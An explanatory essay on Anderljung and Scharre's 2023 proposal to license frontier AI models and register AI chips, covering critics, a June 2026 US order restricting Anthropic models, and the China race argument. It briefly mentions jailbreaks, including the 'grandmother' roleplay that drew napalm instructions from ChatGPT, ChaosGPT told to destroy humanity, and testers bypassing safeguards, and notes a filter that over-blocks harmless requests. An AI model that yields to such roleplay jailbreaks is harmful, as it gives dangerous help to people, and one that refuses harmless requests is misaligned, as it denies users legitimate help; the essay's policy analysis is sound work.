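# Anderljung and Scharre's "How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe" and the argument that AI regulation helps China

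## What the essay proposes

*How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 14 August 2023, is an essay by policy researchers Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre on how the United States should govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anderljung and Scharre want the federal government to license those systems and to keep the chips that train them away from dangerous buyers. They expect these measures to gain time, which governments should use to prepare society for powerful AI available to almost anyone.

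The systems in question are frontier AI models, which are near or beyond the capabilities of the most advanced systems of their day. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a government body's permission to train or release such a model. People who take the light-touch position reject licensing and would govern AI through existing law, liability and transparency rules. The race argument is a separate objection, which holds that the United States should avoid regulating American developers because doing so would let China take the lead. The essay does not rebut this argument, though readers often group it with essays that do. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had published a direct rebuttal in the same magazine two months earlier.

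### The authors and the summer of 2023

Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, and an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had spent much of 2022 on loan to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast in July 2023.

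Scharre was vice president and director of studies at CNAS. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023) records that he served in the Army Rangers and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. He had just written *Four Battlegrounds*, a book on how the United States could prevail over China in AI. In a TIME profile, he worried about accidents as well as adversaries, and thought there might be systems "too dangerous to build or deploy". He admitted that this was a minority view among national-security people, who tend to prioritize staying ahead.

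OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had by then made AI a political subject. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that the public reaction had left him more hopeful about policy than he had expected, though it had also drawn more money and competitors into the field. On 30 May 2023, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signers at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

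The technical groundwork for the essay came out in July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained why the most capable models need their own rules and what those rules might contain. The paper has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and thanks Scharre in its acknowledgements. In a short summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager conceded that having co-authors from companies invites suspicion of bias, and called that suspicion healthy.

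The essay goes further than the July paper on licensing. The paper treated licensing as one of several options, to be reserved for the highest-risk activities, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Anderljung and Scharre recommend it outright. They also discuss how to make society less vulnerable once dangerous capabilities have spread, a subject the paper left to others.

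### Why license at all

Building a chemical or biological weapon has so far required professional training, and Anderljung and Scharre fear that AI will remove that requirement. Their opening example in Foreign Affairs is an experiment from April 2023, in which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory. The system worked out how to make ibuprofen when asked. It also produced instructions for a First World War chemical weapon, and it refused to give instructions for sarin, a nerve gas, only after a web search had brought up the compound's history. In their second example, from March 2022, chemists used an AI system to identify 40,000 toxic chemicals in six hours, many of them new.

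These examples support the worry better than they support the licence. The 2022 experiment used a narrow drug-discovery system, and a frontier licence would not have covered it, because Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI on the grounds that more targeted rules suit them better. In their July paper, they also judged that the general-purpose models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. The case for licensing therefore rested on what later models might do and how hard that was to predict. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly as developers add data and compute (the computing power, chiefly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), but particular skills can arrive suddenly, and users may discover them only after release.

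Once an AI capability exists, it can spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little by comparison, so far more people can misuse a model than can build one. The July paper gives two cases from that spring. Meta had offered the trained parameters, or weights, of its LLaMA model to researchers on application, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. This in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, so anyone can run or modify it. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training a LLaMA model on outputs from an OpenAI system, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The copy did not match the original, as the July paper acknowledges.

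Anderljung and Scharre then turn to control, writing that nobody has worked out how to make AI systems behave reliably as their developers intend. Companies train models to refuse certain requests, but users find ways round the refusals. One person got instructions for napalm from ChatGPT by asking it to play a grandmother who told bedtime stories on the subject. Anderljung and Scharre also acknowledge the limits of the systems of the time, citing a bot called ChaosGPT. An anonymous tester instructed it to destroy humanity, but it got stuck collecting facts about a Soviet hydrogen bomb and posted its plans on Twitter.

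If models are dangerous and hard to control, one response is to stop building them, and some experts had called for a pause. Anderljung and Scharre dismiss the idea in two sentences, arguing that the models are too valuable to the corporations spending billions on them. This is a prediction about what companies will do, and it leaves open whether a pause would be good if governments could get one.

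Anderljung and Scharre believe that regulation can delay the general availability of the riskiest AI systems but cannot keep powerful AI from spreading. Thieves may steal models, hardware gets cheaper every year, engineers find ways to train with less of it, and other countries are trying to build their own chip-making equipment. The delay is useful only if governments use it. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Anderljung compared AI development to crossing a minefield. Developers at the front must find the mines before stepping on them and flag them for those who follow. Somebody must then disarm the mines, because the flags will not keep everyone away forever.

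### The licence, stage by stage

Anderljung and Scharre would apply the licence to frontier models trained on "industrial-scale AI supercomputers", but they give no numerical threshold. The July paper suggests 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetical steps of a training run) as a possible starting point. That was probably more than any developer had used by then. A regulator can check such a threshold before training begins, and only rich developers will cross it. But it becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and someone could take an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it further.

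The July authors disagreed about which models the threshold should identify. Their main definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, so someone has to assess a model's danger before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to cover any model that goes beyond existing capabilities, and the essay's definition is close to theirs.

The Foreign Affairs essay proposes a new regulatory body to run the scheme. It would place the body in either the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, without specifying which.

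1. Before training, the developer assesses the risks of the planned model and reports the findings. The regulator may demand changes to the plan, for example stronger cybersecurity so that nobody steals the model.
2. After training and before deployment (making the trained model available to users), the developer carries out a second and more thorough assessment. It tests for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers and users intend.
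3. The developer sends the results to the regulator, which then examines the model itself and brings in outside teams to look for flaws.
4. The regulator sets the terms of release. It may allow wide availability, forbid release altogether or, as the authors expect in most cases, permit release with safeguards.
5. After release, the regulator can loosen the terms if the model proves safe, or take it off the market if it proves more dangerous than expected.

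Anderljung and Scharre want the agency to err on the side of caution at first, even if that means restricting some models that later turn out to be harmless. The regulator could refuse a release, but they mention only asking firms to adjust their training plans and don't say whether it could forbid a training run. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he preferred requiring one licence to be a frontier developer and another to deploy each frontier model. He thought each new training run should probably need a licence too, but was less sure of that.

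Licensing before release has precedents in new medicines and commercial aircraft. Licensing at the development stage is rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found examples. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. AI licensing would start this early because a thief can take a model before its release, and companies use new models internally long before selling them.

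For the terms of release the July paper sketches four grades, which give some content to the essay's "safe, but only with adequate protections".

| Finding | Example in Anderljung and colleagues | Terms of release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties; close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
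| Severe risks, with some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, bans on some applications, limits on further training by customers |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture unaided | No release; protection against theft, possibly deletion |

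An imaginary company wants to build a research assistant using twice the threshold amount of compute. It trains some small versions first, predicts from them that the full model will be strong in biology, and reports this to the agency. The agency finds that too many employees could copy the weights and tells the company to fix that before it trains the full model. Some months later, the trained model turns out to be good at vaccine design, but given the right questions, it can also predict which changes would help a virus escape a vaccine. The company trains it to refuse those questions and sends in its results, but an outside team working for the agency gets past the refusals within a week.

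The agency now permits a restricted release. Vaccine laboratories may use the model through the company's servers after identity checks, but nobody may retrain it, and the company must watch for misuse and repeat a short risk assessment every three months. If a year passes without trouble and defences against engineered viruses improve, the agency can open the model to more users. If a customer connects the model to laboratory software and it becomes far more capable than the tests had indicated, the agency orders the company to switch it off. The company can do so because the only copy is on its servers. If the agency had allowed an open-weight release, the company could not switch off the copies other people had downloaded. Grading before release is therefore especially important for open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as an important public good in general,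 but because it can't be reversed, they would hold back open release of frontier models until developers can show that it is safe.

### Chips

The licence would bind only developers whom American law can reach, so Anderljung and Scharre rely on hardware controls to restrict everyone else. They observe in Foreign Affairs that training needs large numbers of highly specialised chips, and that only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply the equipment to make them. Washington and its partners already had export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons) on the most advanced AI chips and chip-making tools bound for China. Anderljung and Scharre propose one addition, a registry of chip ownership, to stop prohibited buyers such as rogue states from getting chips through resale.

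The essay mentions the registry in half a sentence. Two months later, Scharre's think tank, CNAS, set out the details in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would pick chips at random by number and give their owners a short deadline to mail them to an American trade office. Staff would check each chip's number, look for tampering and send the chip back. An owner who could not produce the chip would face an investigation.

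The number of inspections is surprisingly small, because the aim is to detect smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer and not to find every missing chip. Let S be the number of controlled chips abroad and N the number smuggled. A randomly chosen chip is where it should be with probability 1 − N/S, and n such checks all come up clean with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To have a probability p of catching at least one smuggled chip, the bureau needs

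n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If a million chips are abroad and 10,000 of them have been smuggled, inspectors would need to check about 229 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. Doing this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, roughly 5% of the bureau's budget. The sample-size calculation assumes that every chip is equally likely to be smuggled, and it works only for chips already in the registry.

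The registry was supposed to stop controlled chips from being smuggled into China. In 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers were getting in hundreds of these chips a year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

### Preparing for the spread

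Anderljung and Scharre base their remaining proposals on the assumption that licences and chip controls will eventually fail. In one of them, they ask legislators to settle when a model's developer is liable for severe harm, which was unclear in 2023. They want a company to be liable if its model gave detailed advice to, say, a school shooter. Companies that expect to pay for such harms have a reason to look for them beforehand. Supporters of the light-touch position also rely on liability, but Anderljung and Scharre want it in addition to licences.

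For biological weapons, Anderljung and Scharre focus on the firms that manufacture DNA to order. A model can help design a pathogen, but somebody still has to make it, and regulation could bar these firms from shipping dangerous sequences to unauthorised customers. Governments would help identify the dangerous sequences, and might monitor sewage and airports for new pathogens. This measure would work whatever model the attacker used, including a stolen or foreign one.

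Anderljung and Scharre are fairly optimistic about faked media. Years of warnings about deepfakes had taught people to distrust images, and the White House had persuaded seven leading AI companies to watermark the pictures, video and audio their systems generate. The companies had made no such promise about AI-generated text, which is much harder to identify. Anderljung and Scharre ask for uniform labelling rules across social media platforms and for investment in tools that detect AI-generated text.

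Some defences will themselves need AI. A DNA manufacturer cannot look up a pathogen that does not exist yet, so it may need a model to recognise one, and cybersecurity firms may need models that find and patch weaknesses before other models exploit them. Anderljung and Scharre call this prospect frightening because it gives AI systems and the companies behind them a great deal of influence, and they admit that attackers already have many ways to manipulate models. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he saw little choice. He hoped the licence would keep tightly controlled frontier models ahead of the older ones in general circulation, so that defenders would always have the better tools. Whether that would be enough depends on whether AI helps attack or defence more, which the July paper lists as an unanswered question.

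### The objections it answers, and the one it leaves alone

Near the end of the Foreign Affairs essay, Anderljung and Scharre consider objections AI companies might raise. Strict rules will slow development and may delay or kill products worth billions. The rules may also keep new firms out, which would reduce innovation and leave a few already powerful companies in control of AI.

Anderljung and Scharre answer the complaint about delay by arguing that medicines and nuclear power made massive progress under regulation. They add that oversight helps people accept a technology (vaccine scepticism would be much worse without it) and gives firms a reason to innovate in safety. The examples show that strict rules and progress can coexist, but not how much slower AI would advance under licensing, which the essay doesn't estimate.

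Anderljung and Scharre respond to the concern about concentration by proposing that governments give responsible researchers access to advanced chips. Congress was considering doing this through a National AI Research Resource, a public supply of data and computing power for academics. That would help a university laboratory run experiments, but a start-up that wanted to sell a frontier model would still have to pay for the assessments. The July paper addresses this problem more directly by suggesting subsidies for smaller developers' compliance costs. Anderljung and colleagues add that a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in compute anyway, so the rules would fall on a handful of rich companies. The full paper still lists centralised power and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, as dangers of licensing.

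The race argument is missing from this list, and the essay names China only once, in the sentence on existing export controls. Both authors knew the argument well. Scharre had written a book on the competition, and 80,000 Hours had asked Anderljung in July whether governments would hesitate to regulate because they were racing China. He said it was hard to tell. Earlier in the interview, he had described competition between states as a danger in itself, because it pushes each of them to build systems quickly without knowing what the systems will do.

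The passage on chips implies a partial answer to the argument that regulation helps China. If a frontier model requires hardware that only the United States and its allies can supply, Washington can hold foreign developers back while its own wait for test results, so the wait reduces the American lead by less than it otherwise would. The licence might even protect the lead, because the review before training is partly meant to prevent theft, and a rival that stole a model would not need the chips to train it. Anderljung and colleagues name adversary governments among those who could quickly obtain a model its developer had failed to secure.

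But Anderljung and Scharre never draw this conclusion, and their own premises limit it. They expect rivals to build their own chip-making equipment and expect training to need less hardware each year, so the protection would eventually run out. The essay doesn't estimate how long the protection or the licensing delays would last, so it leaves open whether the protection would outlast the delays.

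## The light-touch case against licensing AI models

Most critics of AI licensing were responding to the general idea, not to Anderljung and Scharre's essay. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, and his fellow policy analyst Neil Chilson wrote after a May 2023 Senate hearing at which senators and witnesses discussed licensing powerful AI systems. In July, a month before the essay came out, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, replied to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Thierer and Chilson hold the light-touch position. Several other critics want a new regulator or new duties for large developers, and object mainly to licensing individual models.

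### Surveillance and concentrated power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made impossible to misuse. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety must therefore keep the public away from the model and allow only a restricted service, such as a chat window. People inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone else who wants power has a reason to steal the weights, to train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, or to get a senior position at the company or the agency that oversees it.

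Howard thinks that stopping unlicensed training would require surveillance of ordinary people's computers. The chips that train models also run computer games, and in 2023, he writes, gaming machines had more computing capacity than the machines used for AI. Volunteers could pool their home computers to train a model, as they already had for scientific projects. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that Thierer also expected "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules.

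Anderljung and Scharre would license only models trained on industrial-scale supercomputers, which are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the companies supplying the computing power could notice a frontier training run because of its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can monitor that many firms without monitoring people's home computers.

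Surveillance is a more realistic worry for models some way behind the frontier. As training gets cheaper, more people can reproduce a given capability, and a government that still wants to control it has to watch more of them. Anderljung and Scharre avoid this problem by using licensing only to delay the capability's spread.

Anderljung and Scharre have a weaker answer to the objection about concentrated power. If the agency forbids a release, the company keeps a model that the public can't use. Regulators and outside testers would at least see what the model can do, but the essay proposes no rules for the company's own use of it.

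Howard would regulate the use of AI models but not their development. People who deploy AI in high-risk settings such as medicine would be liable for the harm they cause. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is in tension with his own warning that model weights are easy to steal. As Carpenter and Ezell observe, a drug that never reaches the market poses little risk to anyone, but little besides cybersecurity and intellectual property law stops other people from using an unreleased model.

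### Licences and incumbents

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. His *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) draws on the FCC's experience with more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. The government originally expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed, but the licences still kept competitors out. Wheeler expects AI licences to enrich established companies in the same way. He also expects people to build "pirate AI" from free open-source models, and recalls that the FCC once found an illegal radio station in a Brooklyn attic, made up of a laptop and a cheap transmitter.

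However, Wheeler wants a federal agency to enforce standards on every AI provider, so he is not a light-touch critic. He wants the standards to cover a product's effects, not its design. For example, the FCC required the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo to meet limits on radio signals but did not tell the manufacturer how to build it.

Thierer and Chilson also object to the agency. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), they argue that AI has uses in every industry, so an agency qualified to judge them all would become a miniature version of the whole government. Regulators of cars, medicines and consumer goods, they say, already have the relevant expertise and can recall unsafe products. They add that an agency that regulates a single industry is especially prone to capture, and that established firms that help write its first rules can use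 them to raise their rivals' costs.

The comparison with spectrum is imperfect because, as Wheeler himself notes, AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so a spectrum licence has to exclude other applicants, but an AI agency could license every developer that passes its tests. Still, rich firms can more easily afford the tests, and an industry can weaken its public duties whether or not the licensed resource is scarce.

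The essay's offer of public computing power would do little for commercial rivals. Anderljung later conceded more in a January 2024 Lawfare article with Korinek, who had also worked with him on the July paper. They accept that burdens on the leading developers may make the market more concentrated. Besides the subsidies the July paper had suggested, they ask governments to use antitrust law against companies that abuse their position.

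This drawback may be impossible to remove entirely. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can keep track of them and they can afford compliance departments. The open and crowded field that Howard hopes for would be much harder to license.

### Approving a model like a medicine

People often call the licensing proposal an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines in the United States. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Firms test more carefully because the regulator can refuse approval, and the test results give the regulator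 evidence on which to base a refusal.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the system works for medicines because of conditions that took decades to develop. A drug is a definite molecule with a known sponsor. Scientists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. The regulator can see that the trials are taking place, and a company would struggle to sell a drug outside the system because doctors and insurers would reject it.

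Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and it's unclear when the result counts as a new product. Nobody has an agreed list of possible catastrophes, let alone their probabilities. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish their research once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

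Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that their argument does not prove that licensing AI models is impossible. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect most medicines and remove them from the market, but not approve them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that they work. AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with reporting requirements while tests improve. But they acknowledge that a government learning from experience may not recover from the first catastrophe.

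Anderljung and Scharre use medicines, aircraft and nuclear power as precedents, and each supports a different part of their case:

- **Medicines** show that a government can require tests before sale. They also show how much measurement a regulator needs before it can judge the results.
- **Aircraft** are a better model for how a licence might fit with other rules. Anderljung and Korinek point out that the Federal Aviation Administration approves each new aeroplane, while separate rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites.
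- **Nuclear power** shows that licensing is practical when nobody can easily build the product in secret. This is true of a frontier training run for now, but not of a copied model. It is an odd example of progress under strict rules, because American utilities ordered very few reactors after the 1970s, though people dispute how far regulation was to blame.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should not target models. A compute threshold was a reasonable stand-in for danger when models became more capable mainly through more training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it works on a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. Regulators would also have to decide whether the total includes failed training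 runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If dangerous capabilities were the trigger instead, as in the July paper's main definition, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. They argue that once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They consider AI developers more like banks than drug makers. As an example, they suggest applying the rules to any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Regulating the company would also cover dangers that a model licence might miss, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm.

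They are just as critical of regulating how AI is used, which Howard, Thierer and Chilson prefer. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions about consumers. Its wording was so broad that a small firm might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

The company-based approach is compatible with licensing, since a spending threshold can trigger a licence requirement as easily as a reporting duty. Anderljung's preferred scheme already included a licence for each frontier developer.

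Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether restricting models is justified. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a government intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The licence Anderljung and Scharre propose has the first two features but presumably not the third, since they want a new legal regime.

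Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that one restriction could lead to others. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a government that seriously wants to contain a capability will have to restrict those models too, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by screening DNA orders and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. Anderljung and Scharre also want much of this. The two pairs disagree mostly about how much time restrictions can gain, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a useful head start.

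Anderljung and Korinek respond to the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the developer. For the riskiest systems they suggest a "safety case", in which the company must show that its model poses no unacceptable risk and the regulator probes the evidence. They argue that the regulator should not have to prove a model dangerous before stopping it, because the company knows far more about the technology. They concede that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. They also say regulation may have to shift towards how models are used if small open models come to dominate.

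But a safety case doesn't supply the missing measurements. If neither side can estimate the risk, the outcome depends heavily on what officials consider acceptable.

### Arbitrary power and the order of June 2026

Thierer and Chilson had objected to such discretion in 2023. They said that an auditor of algorithms, unlike an auditor of accounts, has no correct answer to check against, because people rank safety, privacy and accuracy differently. They also argued that formal approval would give opponents of AI several chances to block a product and let politicians meddle with systems that produce speech.

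Supporters of prior approval expect it to make regulation more predictable. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak contrast prior approval with the "whack-a-mole approach" of acting against one AI product after another. They add that companies have a strong reason to comply if they can't sell without approval, whereas rich technology firms budget for fines.

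In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a frontier model without a licensing law. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide.

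In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the flaw serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other public models had the same capabilities.

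On 26 June, the department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless requests more often.

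Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments. The company will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials can test them and their safeguards before broad release. It will quickly report significant bypasses and misuse. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

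| | Licence proposed by Anderljung and Scharre | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new licensing regime and regulatory body | Probably existing export regulations |
| Testing before release | Required, and the regulator uses the results to set the terms | Voluntary, with no formal link to a decision |
| Threshold | Frontier models trained on industrial-scale supercomputers; no figure | None published |
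| Timing | Before training, before release and afterwards | Three days after release |
| Terms | Anything from wide release to none, open to revision | No access for foreign nationals; eased after 14 days and lifted after 18 |

The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely used a type of letter that immediately requires a company to get an export licence, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. He also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2024 Anderljung and Korinek reviewed the powers a government might stretch to stop a dangerous release and found that none was designed for that purpose. They did not mention export controls, which were not designed for it either.

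There were also grounds to suspect a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The digital rights group EFF regards the export controls as further retaliation. But Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which suggests that officials' concern about such models extended beyond Anthropic.

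Thierer and Chilson (2026) object to the order, though they blame Anthropic for stirring up fear of AI. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, they compare the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. They expect companies to hold back new models because nobody knows what will provoke the next order. The libertarian Cato Institute likewise called the process worse than formal licensing, which at least guarantees due process.

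Supporters of licensing were also unhappy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself believes that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Both camps therefore asked Congress for a statute, though Thierer and Chilson still oppose requiring approval before release.

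The order supports the critics' prediction that officials will use such power unpredictably. It also weakens the case for no licensing law, because the absence of one did not protect Anthropic. It is harder to say how a statutory agency would have behaved. Carpenter and Ezell's account of approval depends on a link between tests and the veto. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but no rule connected those tests to the decision to block it.

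Anderljung and Scharre's licence would make that connection before release, but not afterwards. They specify no standard of evidence, duty to give reasons or right of appeal for pulling a model from the market. Their agency, which might even have been part of the same Commerce Department, could have withdrawn Fable 5 on the basis of the same report.

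## Would regulation let China take the lead?

The race argument was already common in Washington when Anderljung and Scharre published their essay. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that one "peril" of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Altman favoured licensing at the same hearing, so he meant this as a caution about how to regulate. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said that month that the United States was in a "relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, had claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

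Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, took this argument furthest in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling China's population and intends to spread that system of control abroad. He argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it, and that American companies should therefore build it as fast as they can.

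The argument needs four premises:

1. Rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down as well.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

The assumptions behind the argument that regulation helps China can be true of one rule and false of another. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan would hardly slow them, but a two-year ban on training would slow every company that obeyed it.

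### Two replies from 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding replied in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. They argued that fears of China overtaking the United States were overblown, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked. Chinese researchers had told them that China's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some famous Chinese models were also weaker than they looked. WuDao 2.0, released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT.

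Chinese developers also depended on foreign technology. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia, and only three that used Chinese chips. Much Chinese work reproduced or adjusted research from abroad. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared China to a cyclist who rides in the slipstream of faster ones and would probably slow down if they did. Of their points, this is the most likely to remain true, because it could be true however long the lead is.

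They added that China regulated AI more strictly than the United States did. Rules that took effect in January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, which meant policing content that contradicted the party. Draft rules from April would have made developers verify that their training data was true. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

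Anderljung was more hesitant when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July. He gave no estimate of China's lag and worried more about the race itself. He said competition during the Industrial Revolution probably pushed states to educate people and give women the vote, but he doubted that competition over AI would have similar benefits.

Anderljung thought rules adopted only in the United States would still be worth having, though much less valuable than international ones. Training a model is expensive, so a developer would rather build one version for the whole world. A rule that affects training may therefore spread to other countries, as California's limits on car emissions spread across the United States. A rule that companies can satisfy by adjusting a finished model probably won't spread. He would apply the rules to any model sold in a country, because a rule that covered only data centres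 located there would encourage companies to train elsewhere.

This partly answers the race argument, because a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would face the same tests as OpenAI. But the rule would not apply to models used only in China, and it would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### How far behind China is

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared four months earlier. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Abiri puts the training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but notes that the whole project probably cost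 far more.

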